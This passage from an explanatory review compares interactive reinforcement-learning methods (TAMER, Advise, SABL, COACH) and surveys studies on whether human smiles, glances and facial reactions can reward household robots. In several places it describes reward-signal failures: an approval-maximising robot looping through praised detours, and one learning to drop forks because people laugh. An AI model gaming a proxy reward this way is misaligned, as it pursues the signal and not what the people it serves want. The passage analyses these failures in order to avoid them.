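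Knox and Stone also tried a version of the maze with a pit that the robot had to avoid. When reaching the water or the pit ended the task, the weaker planner did better than the thorough one, probably because it was worse at finding the cycles. Improving an algorithm's ability to maximise approval can thus make its behaviour worse. For practical uses, they recommended short-sighted learning.

### Approval as something to predict

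The most short-sighted approach is their own earlier method, TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had the learner build a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in state s. The learner then chooses whichever action has the highest prediction:

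action = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

When feedback h arrives, the program calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It does not add up future feedback, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. On this view, a good robot does what the person would approve of most at this moment.

TAMER can ignore the future because it relies on the person to think ahead. If the woman at the table smiles when the robot waits, because she knows that waiting will turn out well, the robot does not have to work out the consequences itself. It also cannot get stuck in a cycle, since a smile expected two steps from now does not influence what it does. In the plate example, it would compare +2 for finishing with −0.5 for stepping away, and finish.

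The method fails if the person rates only the immediate result. In the wine glass example, taking the glass earned 4 at once, while waiting earned nothing at first and 10 at the next step, so TAMER would take the glass. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in a simulated grid. TAMER did well there when the feedback marked each action as right or wrong, but poorly when it gave only the immediate reward. The paper notes that people seldom give feedback based only on immediate reward, which makes this less of a problem in practice. A more serious drawback is that the trainer has to micromanage, because the robot learns only which action to take in each situation and has no goal to guide it if the situation changes.

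TAMER also needs to know which action the person was judging. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and the feedback on it at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that acts 30 times a second will have started some 18 actions within that window. TAMER deals with this by dividing the credit. Its designer chooses a probability distribution f(x) for the delay, and an action that took place between t₁ and t₂ seconds before the feedback gets a share equal to the probability that the feedback was meant for it:

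credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

Suppose the robot starts a new action every 0.2 seconds and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The action in progress when the button press arrives gets no credit, because the person has not had time to react to it. The three actions before it get a third each. Some of that credit goes to the wrong actions, but if the person keeps praising the same behaviour, the right action will get credit every time, while the actions around it vary. As with the noisy readings discussed earlier, repetition helps only if the errors are random. An action that always comes just before the right one, such as turning towards the sink, will keep sharing its credit.

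The choice of distribution can make a large difference. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network so that it could learn from images. According to a review, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), Deep TAMER performed well when credit was spread evenly over delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds, and far worse with a distribution that favoured delays of well under a second. Although people can press a button within a second, they may need to watch for longer to form a judgement.

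TAMER learns quickly. In the original experiments, nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing an average of 66 lines. Most of the other algorithms that Knox and Stone listed had learned nothing by then. The best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER's trainers mostly stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve its play. In the task with the car and the hills, TAMER outperformed a standard algorithm for the first five attempts, and then the two performed about equally. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program, and in the car task the four without a background in computer science did as well as the rest.

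A robot can become better at a task than the person who trains it. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER beat human experts at an Atari bowling game after 15 minutes of training. People can often recognise a good throw that they could not have made themselves, which is one reason to ask them for approval instead of a demonstration.

Where a programmed reward also exists, the two can work together. Knox and Stone tried several combinations, which Poole and Lee summarise. One of the most successful, action biasing, lets the robot learn the value Q from the programmed reward and adds the predicted approval only when it chooses an action:

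action = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)]

The number β sets how much approval counts. Because the approval never enters the sum of future rewards, it can influence a decision without making a cycle look valuable. But the designer still has to write the programmed reward, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for using approval.

### Approval as evidence

TAMER treats more feedback as a sign of a better action. But a trainer who presses the button three times for one good action and once for another may only have been more enthusiastic the first time. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method called Advise that uses feedback as direct labels on the policy. Advise treats each piece of feedback as a vote, possibly mistaken, on whether the action was right. By this standard, a good robot takes the action most likely to be right, given all the votes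 so far.

The calculation follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be the probability that any one vote is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" votes for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the robot had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the action is right is

P(right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a trainer is correct 80 per cent of the time, one vote in favour of an action gives an 80 per cent probability that it is right, and a lead of three votes gives about 98 per cent. If the trainer is correct only 60 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes gives 77 per cent. A trainer who presses buttons at random has a C of 0.5, and the probability stays at 50 per cent however many votes there are. The formula weights each person's votes by their reliability, but somebody has to estimate C first, and the calculation assumes that one person's mistakes are independent of each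 other.

In a review published by NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, a reviewer objects that a count of right and wrong labels is really a value under another name. The objection has some merit, since the robot still has a number for each action. But the number measures how sure the robot should be that the action is right, and the robot does not collect it again each time it goes round a loop. In the plate example, more votes for stepping towards the sink would make the robot more confident about that step, but would give it no reason to step away first.

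Advise learns only from the feedback people give, while SABL, or Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, also learns from their silence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) introduces SABL and reports that trainers follow different strategies, with some of them using a lack of feedback to show whether an action was correct. The algorithm models a trainer's habits as the probabilities that the person will stay silent after a right action and after a wrong one.

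How a robot should interpret a host's silence depends on how that host usually gives feedback. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. One host thanks the robot for 70 per cent of its right actions and ignores all of its mistakes, so she is silent after 30 per cent of right actions and 100 per cent of wrong ones. When she is silent, the probability that the action was right is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1), or 23 per cent, so the robot should treat her silence as evidence of a mistake. Another host never thanks the robot but complains about 80 per cent of its mistakes. When he is silent, the probability that the action was right is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 83 per cent, so the robot should treat his silence as evidence that the action was right.

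A robot in a new home does not know its trainer's strategy for giving feedback. Loftin and colleagues therefore built a second version of their algorithm that infers the strategy from the feedback as it learns the task. In experiments with people, both versions learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. The task was a contextual bandit, a series of separate choices in which no action affects what happens next, so the experiments did not test whether people can teach a long sequence of actions this way. Simulated trainers gave similar results on tasks with sequences, but they followed strategies set by a programmer.

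*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) also stresses how much trainers differ from each other. The same trainer's feedback can vary from day to day too. A host who thanks the robot often in its first week may stop once it works well, so her silence changes from a bad sign to a good one.

Neither Advise nor SABL accounts for a person who grades on progress. In the experiment with the virtual dog, people praised a step if the dog had done worse before and criticised the same step if it had not. If a trainer approves of a detour five times while the dog is clumsy, then disapproves five times once it knows the shorter route, both judgements are clear and neither is a mistake. But they cancel out, and Δ returns to zero as though the trainer had never expressed an opinion.

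### Approval as a comment on progress

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for such trainers. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action was than what the robot would usually do. By this standard, a good robot keeps improving on its past behaviour until the person sees nothing left to correct.

COACH does not store a predicted reward or a probability of being right. It changes the policy directly. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine how likely each action is, π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s, f for the feedback, and α for a small learning rate. After each piece of feedback, the program makes the update

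θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) gives extra weight to rare actions, which would otherwise have little influence because the robot seldom tries them.

In the wine glass example, the robot at first waited 20 per cent of the time, and waiting had an advantage of +4. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number, the strength of the preference for waiting, and α is 0.1. Feedback of +4 for waiting raises the probability of waiting from 20 to about 26 per cent, while feedback of −1 for taking the glass raises it only to 20.3 per cent. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot improves, so fading feedback is consistent with COACH, although it is a problem for a robot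 that maximises reward.

COACH handles delay by applying each piece of feedback to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

The program then uses e in the update instead of only the latest term. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the record fades. On MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, a λ of 0.95 halved the weight of an action in just under half a second. With a λ of 0.9999, halving took almost four minutes, so a single reward could strengthen a whole chain of behaviour.

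### When does COACH converge?

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. This requires the feedback to equal, on average, the action value Q minus some amount that does not depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition because it is Q − V, and V is the same for every action in a given state.

The basic rule therefore still works when a trainer is too generous or too harsh, provided that the bias is the same for every action in a given state. Participants in the dog experiment punished the dog that had always been mediocre, even though its advantage was about zero. That would do no harm if they were equally hard on all of its options, but the experiment looked at only one step, so it cannot show whether they were. Bias is more of a problem with a long eligibility trace, which passes some of the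 credit to earlier actions. If people are more generous in one part of the house, the robot will learn to go there.

The trainer must also judge the robot against its actual policy, which people can't see and have to estimate from what the robot does. A host who has been away for a week may praise an action that was an improvement when she left but is now worse than what the robot usually does.

Shah and colleagues later found that the original COACH algorithm gives every step the same weight, although a learner with a discount factor below 1 should give less weight to later steps. If the feedback is an immediate reward or a right-or-wrong label, COACH therefore behaves as if the discount factor were 1. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. A learner with a discount factor below 0.6 should go right, but COACH would learn to go left.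 They accept the original argument for feedback that is an advantage.

Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and does not let the trace fade. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a robot which always acts correctly earns 1 point per step for ever, so it does not cover a task that stops at the goal. In such a task, a robot might get 1 for finishing, 0 for stepping away from the goal and 1 for stepping back towards it. At a discount factor of 0.95, going back and forth would then be worth 0.95 ÷ 0.0975, or about 9.7, compared with 1 for finishing. E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of whatever feedback it gets, so the positive reward cycle would return.

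### Training a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer used a games controller to send −1, +1 or +4, and the +4 button also selected the long trace. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Training and checking each behaviour took less than two minutes in total.

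Three of the behaviours were direct responses to the ball, such as following it or backing away when it came close. The other two built on behaviours the robot had already learned. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4. Animal trainers call this lure training. To make the robot go back and forth between the two objects, the trainer taught it to approach and then turn away from each one separately.

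This is strong evidence that a few minutes of well-chosen feedback can train a physical robot. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary owners could do the same, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and chose the strategies to suit it. The researchers had also built the robot's vision around the colours of the two objects, so it did not have to learn what was relevant.

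TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at the other two, and tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case that shows why. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was present and to drive forwards when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forwards.

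TAMER predicts the size of the feedback, so the single reward lowered its prediction for staying because it was smaller than expected. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving forwards. A reward of 1 gives an error of 1 − 5 = −4. If the model corrects 60 per cent of the error, its prediction for staying falls to 2.6, which is below the prediction for driving forwards. The robot therefore drove forwards, although the trainer had meant to encourage it to stay. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. This is a considerable advantage if a family's smiles grow smaller as the novelty wears off.

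Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a neural network that learns from raw images. In the computer game Minecraft, their Deep COACH learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room within 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The patrol is awkward to reward by formula. For example, a robot that earned points at each corner and lost them for crossing the middle would stay in one corner.

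In these tasks, the original COACH sometimes came to favour one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. Deep COACH avoids this by keeping the probabilities of its actions close to equal, so that a little feedback has a visible effect. Deep TAMER learned to find the block but had trouble with the patrol. It sometimes got stuck turning left and right, because the time windows for successive pieces of feedback overlapped and praise for one turn also counted towards the other. Deep COACH had lapses too, but almost always recovered from them. The trainers were again two of the authors, who had slowed the game down to have time to react and had spent a long time tuning the settings.

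### Why has no method won?

Each method works only when people give the kind of feedback it assumes. The table compares how the methods respond to three things trainers commonly do.

| What the person does | Reward-maximiser | TAMER | SABL | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Records a reward of zero | Changes nothing | Treats silence as evidence, depending on the person's habits | Changes nothing |
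| Praises an action less than before | Lowers its estimate of the reward | Lowers its prediction and may switch to another action | Adds one more vote for the action | Makes the action more likely |
| Praises an action at first, then criticises it | Moves its estimate towards the newer feedback | Moves its prediction towards the newer feedback | Lets the votes cancel out | Makes the action more likely, then less likely |

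COACH responds most sensibly to the second and third habits, but it learns nothing from silence, which may be most of what a household robot receives. SABL can learn from silence but has no good way to handle rising standards. TAMER is safe from cycles and needs only a simple model, but its trainer has to think ahead for it. Only an agent that maximised reward and was trained as if the task never ended showed clear signs of learning the goal behind the feedback, and only in a maze of 30 squares.

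People also use the same feedback for different purposes. Sophie's players used one reward signal to judge, to encourage and to hint at what came next. None of these algorithms would interpret a reward for the empty bowl as a hint. To tell these uses apart, a method would need a much more detailed model of the trainer than SABL's estimate of how often the person stays silent, and it would have to learn that model from the same scarce feedback it uses to learn the task.

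The experiments so far are not enough to rank the methods. Poole and Lee point out that MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with the original TAMER but not with improved versions of TAMER or with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also note that one extension of Deep TAMER learned from artificial feedback, not from real people. Shah and colleagues used computed feedback too. In their grid, TAMER performed poorly when the feedback was an action's advantage, although they cite other experiments in which it performed well. Ordinary people trained the original TAMER, while COACH and Deep COACH were trained by their inventors, so a difference in results could come from the trainer as easily as from the algorithm.

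The 2025 experiment with decoded brain responses does not rank the algorithms either, because it compared sources of reward rather than ways of learning from the same signal. A fair test would have the same untrained people teach a physical robot with each algorithm in turn, over several weeks, long enough for their standards to rise and their interest to fade.

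## How often do people react, and what do their smiles and glances mean?

People who train a robot with buttons often stop pressing them, so the argument that approval is abundant depends on the reactions they show anyway. For that argument to hold, those reactions have to be frequent and vary with how well the robot did. Most of the evidence on both points comes from researchers filming people while a robot made mistakes.

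### Counting reactions

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, counted reactions outside the laboratory. They set up a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for six hours a day over about three weeks and let passers-by order from a touch screen. The researchers programmed occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the cup, and the robot also made unplanned ones. The robot served 49 people in 39 sessions, alone or in groups of up to seven. Participants saw 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42.

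The conditions favoured a high count of reactions. The customers had stepped over a taped line to try something new, and had little to do while they waited for their drinks. The researchers who coded the videos knew when each error had happened, and they counted anything from a smile to walking away as a reaction. A robot also needs people to react differently when it does well, so how people react during the rest of each session matters as much as how they react to errors.

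| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 sessions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

The two columns cover different lengths of time. An average session lasted more than five minutes, while a first reaction to an error lasted only about nine seconds. The similar percentages therefore suggest that people smiled more per minute when something went wrong. If the robot had treated every smile as praise, it might have learned to make more mistakes. Grimaces and helping hands appeared only with errors, but people did not grimace at most errors.

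People were far more expressive in groups than alone. Groups volunteered extra information, such as the cause, about 96 per cent of the errors they saw, while people alone did so for 15 per cent. Groups also spoke about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes for people alone.

Seven people came back to the robot. Five of them stopped filming it, and three paid it less attention, for instance by looking at their phones while it worked. Three also reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". Like the people who trained the virtual dog, they judged the robot by its past performance.

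The first reaction also came slowly, on average 19 seconds after an error became visible, whereas people who give feedback on purpose usually take less than a second. Some errors also had consequences that drew further reactions. In one session the robot dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it anyway, and brewed a cup of hot water. If it had linked the customers' later reactions to its latest action, it would have identified the brewing as the error instead of the dropped capsule.

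Laboratory recordings contain a similar mix of reactions. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 videos of robots that served drinks, assembled toys, asked for directions or learned a task from a human teacher. Across 578 errors, people smiled 314 times, laughed 98 times and grimaced 124 times, so smiles and laughs outnumbered grimaces by more than three to one. The researchers chose videos that contained errors and coded only the errors, so these counts don't show how people behaved when all went well.

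People therefore react freely to an unfamiliar robot's mistakes. Neither study measured how often they react to a familiar robot that does its job properly, and a household robot would depend mostly on those reactions. Cobot's users seldom judged what it did, even though they could do so with a one-word command.

### Detecting errors from faces

If people's reactions carry information, a computer should be able to tell from a face that something has gone wrong. For *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) used webcams to film people's faces as they watched 46 short videos. Forty showed a person or a robot failing at something, and six showed a success. After dropping people who quit early or whose recordings were unusable, they had 2,452 reactions from 54 people. Some people laughed where others looked worried, some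 reacted before a failure because they saw it coming, and some never reacted.

The researchers trained three versions of a neural network, each with a different way of labelling the video frames. When they tested the networks on people who also appeared in the training data, precision, the share of predictions that were correct, averaged between 90 and 96 per cent. When they left one person at a time out of the training data and tested the networks on that person, two versions did no better than chance and the third averaged 64 per cent.

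Some of the same researchers then tried a different sensor. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, gave 30 people a neckband with two infrared cameras that pointed up at the chin and cheeks. A neural network converted the images into 52 measurements of the face and three of the head's angle. To calibrate the system, each person spent about five minutes copying expressions in front of a phone that measured their face directly. They then watched ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten without a failure. The researchers analysed data from 25 of the participants.

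On people who were not in its training data, the best detector was right 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for one that used measurements from an ordinary webcam. Even a program that always answered "no error" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, because that share of the frames came from videos without an error. On a measure that gives both kinds of frame equal weight, the neckband scored 66.7 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing.

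The detector did much better after training on 5 per cent of one participant's data. It classified 84.7 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 78.8 per cent for the webcam. This suggests that a robot could adapt to its owner's face, but the test was lenient. The researchers drew the 5 per cent at random from the whole session, so the training data could have included moments from the clips used to test the detector. It may partly have recognised how the person looked during a particular clip. Holding back whole videos would be a stricter test.

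In both of those experiments, people sat and watched recordings. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) tested a detector live with 28 people who built a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm. Half of them had to report the robot's errors aloud. For the other half, the robot also monitored their faces and speech for signs of surprise. When it detected a possible error, it stopped and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?"

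The monitoring robot caught every error, but it detected only 38.5 per cent of them from people's unprompted reactions during assembly and 53.8 per cent during packing. People reported the rest themselves. The face model had been trained on a different assembly task and not on packing, so some of its training carried over to new tasks. One participant had not planned to report a mistake, doubting that the robot could fix it, but did so when the robot asked.

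Asking a question is a good way to use a noisy signal, because after a false alarm the person only has to give a brief answer. But that answer is explicit feedback, so the system is less useful as evidence that a robot can learn from reactions alone. The system also had to decide only whether something had gone wrong, while a robot learning a task has to know which of several outcomes was better.

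Cui and colleagues tested that finer judgement on human readers. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi and earned 6 dollars for each passenger it picked up, but lost 1 dollar when it hit a roadblock and 5 when it hit a parked car. Six of the researchers then watched the participants' faces next to a version of the game that disguised the three kinds of object, and tried to rank the objects by value. Guessing would put any two objects in the right order half the time. The six readers averaged about 60 per cent, and the best reached 78 per cent, the only score clearly better than chance. The faces therefore contained information about value, but most of the readers could not extract much of it, even though the participants had money at stake and nothing else to watch.

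### What a smile means

Smiles were among the most common gestures in that experiment, but Cui and colleagues found no strong link between them and either gains or losses. Frowns tended to accompany losses, and nods tended to accompany gains. The finding about smiles would not have surprised psychologists, but it is a problem for a robot that treats smiles as rewards.

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) watched bowlers, who see the result while facing the pins and then turn round to face their friends. Across 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled when they were looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after knocking down all the pins. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling* reports that after a strike or a spare, 4 per cent smiled while still facing the pins and 42 per cent smiled once they had turned round. Kraut writes in *Why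 Bowlers Smile* that other researchers have replicated the work several times.

In the same study, hockey fans did smile after events that favoured their team, as well as when they were socialising. However, the 663 pedestrians observed smiled only slightly more in good weather, but much more when they were in conversation. Kraut and Johnston concluded that smiling is strongly linked to social contact and erratically linked to emotion. At the dinner table, the woman's smile may therefore depend more on whether a friend has just caught her eye than on what the robot did with her glass.

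People also smile when things go badly. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, Dutch and Chinese children played a game alone or in pairs. They smiled in 92 of 126 recordings, 47 after a win and 45 after a loss. In *Smiling in Pain*, adults made the mouth movement of a smile more during painful heat than during harmless warmth, and most when their partner was in the room.

In the experiment most relevant to robots, *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 people to test a frustrating web form. While a large timer ran, the form rejected their answers over the date format and the length of a text box, then required them to decipher almost illegible distorted letters. It also displayed a false claim that 94.5 per cent of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. In 90 per cent of cases,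 people smiled while using the form, although they reported being very frustrated. When the researchers asked 15 other people to recall a frustrating experience and show it on their faces, 90 per cent did not smile. A robot trained to recognise frustration from acted expressions would therefore misread most frustrated users.

Hoque and colleagues then compared these smiles with smiles at a video of a laughing baby. Human judges did worse than chance on the frustrated smiles, usually mistaking them for delight. A program that tracked how each smile developed over time told the two kinds apart with 92 per cent accuracy. It only had to choose between two laboratory situations, but the result is evidence against the idea that smiles are hopelessly ambiguous. A smile's timing can carry information that its shape does not, and a computer may be able to detect this information when people can't.

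Giuliani and colleagues suspected that their participants were smiling out of frustration, but had not asked them how they felt. One man kept smiling and laughing as a robot bartender repeatedly asked his companion for the same order. He stopped as soon as the experimenter explained that the system had a fault, although the robot kept asking. He may have been amused while he thought the robot was being socially inept, and lost interest once he knew it was broken.

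Some smiles at errors may express real approval. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* reports an experiment in which people liked a deliberately faulty robot significantly better than a flawless one. A robot could read those people's feelings perfectly and still wrongly conclude that they approved of how it did its job, when they actually liked the robot itself.

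### How closely faces follow feelings

Psychologists disagree on how much a face reveals about emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same expression can also go with different emotions, or none, as when someone scowls in concentration.

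To interpret an expression, we need to know how often a feeling produces it and how often it appears without that feeling. People grimaced at the coffee robot after only a fifth of the errors, but nobody grimaced at anything else. Smiles were frequent both after errors and at other times.

A more radical view is that facial expressions are tools for influencing other people. Fridlund (1991) cites experiments in which the presence of others changed people's expressions while they bowled, watched films, or tasted and smelled things. He suggests that even when people are alone, their expressions depend on an imagined audience. On this view, a smile at a friend's spilled wine may mean "don't worry about it", whatever the person smiling thinks of the spill.

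However, there is good evidence that some expressions are linked to feelings in consistent ways. People across many cultures recognise the same six basic expressions at better than chance levels. All About Psychology notes that children who have been blind from birth smile in much the same situations as sighted children. These regularities give a robot a starting point for working out what a person feels, but they don't show whether the robot caused the feeling.

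Local customs also make smiles harder to interpret. In the game experiment, 12 recordings of smiling Dutch winners came from children playing alone and 12 from pairs. Among the Chinese children, 19 of the 23 recordings of smiling winners came from pairs.

If people use facial expressions to communicate, a robot would learn more from them when people treat it as part of their audience. Giuliani and colleagues found little sign that people do. People smiled about half as often per error when they used the robot alone as when they were in a group, and they laughed far less. They almost never laughed when no experimenter was visible. This last comparison is imperfect because most of the errors with a hidden experimenter probably came from the only study that hid the experimenter, in which people built toys. But if the pattern holds, a robot that works for someone who lives alone will see fewer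 reactions than one in a busy family.

### Why a glance is ambiguous

A glance is even weaker evidence of approval, because people look at things that please, puzzle or alarm them. If the woman at the table watches the robot's hand as it nears her glass, she may like how carefully it moves, or she may be worried that it will spill her wine.

During the errors in Giuliani and colleagues' videos, people often looked back and forth between the robot, the objects in front of them and anyone else present, which the researchers describe as literally looking for a solution. People who could see an experimenter tended to look at the experimenter. People who could not see one looked at the robot's head more than six times as often as those who could. A long look at the robot may therefore be a request for help, much as infants look at their mothers when unsure whether to cross a drop.

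The coffee robot's customers looked away during 56 per cent of sessions when nothing was going wrong, but during only 23 per cent of errors. The errors were much shorter, which explains some of the difference, and passers-by prompted many of the glances away. Still, a person who trusts a machine has little reason to watch it. If a robot counted attention as approval, it could learn to repeat behaviour that people felt they had to supervise.

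Gaze is more useful for working out what a reaction is about. If someone frowns at the glass in the robot's gripper, the frown probably concerns the glass, but if they are looking at a phone, the robot should probably ignore the frown. Stiber, Khan and colleagues recommend using gaze to identify what caused a reaction before deciding what it means.

### How many reactions does a judgement need?

A simple calculation shows how many weak signals it takes to reach a firm judgement. Suppose people smile after 30 per cent of a robot's good actions and 20 per cent of its bad ones. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is generous given how weakly smiles tracked gains and losses in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

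The robot starts with even odds that an action was good. Each smile multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Each occasion without a smile multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident, the robot needs odds of 19 to 1.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. If the action really is good, people smile 30 per cent of the time, so each occasion adds on average

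0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.028

Dividing the target, ln 19 ≈ 2.94, by the unrounded average gives about 105 occasions. A button that people press correctly 90 per cent of the time adds 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76 per press on average, so about two presses are enough.

A robot guided by smiles would therefore need around fifty times as many responses as one guided by a button. That may be too many even if reacting takes people no effort, because all 105 responses have to concern the same action in the same kind of situation. If the robot comes across a half-full glass once an evening, it will need about three and a half months to learn whether one way of handling it is right, and by then its owner's standards may have changed.

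Rarer reactions can be far more informative. Suppose people grimace after 21 per cent of errors, as they did at the coffee robot, and after 1 per cent of good actions. A single grimace then raises the probability of an error from 50 to about 95 per cent. Since people don't grimace after most errors, the robot would need six or seven occasions on average to identify a bad action. It would need about 15 to become equally confident that an action was good, because it would have to rely on the absence of grimaces. The 1 per cent is a guess. Nobody grimaced except after errors, but there were only 39 sessions. Still, the calculation suggests that a robot should look for distinctive reactions before common ones, although it would then learn mostly what to avoid.

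### When more reactions make things worse

These calculations assume that the robot knows how often people smile at good and bad actions. Suppose it relies on the same rates of 30 and 20 per cent, but has joined a family that finds its clumsiness funny. Whenever it drops a fork, someone smiles 40 per cent of the time. Each dropped fork then adds on average

0.4 × ln 1.5 + 0.6 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.082

to the logarithm of the odds that dropping forks is good. After about 36 forks the robot will be 95 per cent sure that it is doing the right thing, and after 105 it will be more than 99.9 per cent sure. It reaches the wrong conclusion almost three times as fast as it reached the right one in the earlier example, because the family's amusement is a stronger signal than ordinary approval. With these assumed rates, the robot will come to approve of any action that makes people smile more than about 25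 per cent of the time, however bad the action is.

Adding more people does not necessarily help. Stiber, Khan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share, which would filter out one person's smile at a phone message. But they observed that one person's reaction could set off everyone else's, so shared reactions may not be independent.

The robot could not discover its mistake from smiles alone, because each additional laugh would fit its existing interpretation. It could learn a different meaning for this family's smiles only from occasions when something else, such as a spoken complaint or the sight of a broken glass, showed how well it had done.

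## How much have machines learned from faces, voices and brain signals?

The robot whose family laughed at dropped forks went wrong because it judged its performance only by their laughter. Researchers who train machines on people's reactions usually avoid this problem by adding a second source of information about what the reactions mean. This may be a fixed rule for each expression, a key that the person also presses, a payment that depends on the machine's success, or a set of staged errors. How much the machine learned from the reactions themselves depends on how much this second source contributed and how much the machine already knew.

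### Early experiments with faces and laughter

At first, researchers decided in advance what each facial expression meant. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 experiment by Joost Broekens in which a simulated robot received a programmed reward plus a fixed number for each expression on the trainer's face. It learned significantly faster than one that received only the programmed reward. The trainer wore nine face stickers to help the camera recognise the expressions, and so was almost certainly aware of the camera.

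In 2016, Vivek Veeriah, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton proposed face valuing, a method that learns to predict value, the reward to expect from now on, from the features of the user's face. According to Cui and colleagues, negative feedback that the user gave by hand supervised this learning. If a user tends to frown shortly before giving negative feedback, the frown comes to predict it, and the program can change course before the feedback arrives.

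The task was to choose a grip, and face valuing reduced the explicit feedback the user had to give. However, these preliminary results came from one well-trained user. The program also chose its actions from the user's face alone, so although it could let go when the user frowned, it could not learn which grip suits a cup.

For voices, Li and colleagues cite two experiments in which a robot adjusted its humour using a reward calculated from the audience's laughs and smiles. They also describe a chess companion for children that chose between ways of showing empathy and was rewarded when the child's mood improved. Reactions are easy to use in these cases because the robot is meant to produce them. Laughter shows that a joke has succeeded, but people may also laugh when a robot fails at a task, such as by dropping a fork.

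### Predicting a key press from a face

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes using TAMER to train a program to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors pressed one key for good and another for bad while a camera filmed them. The researchers excluded some people, such as those who pressed keys at random, which left 498.

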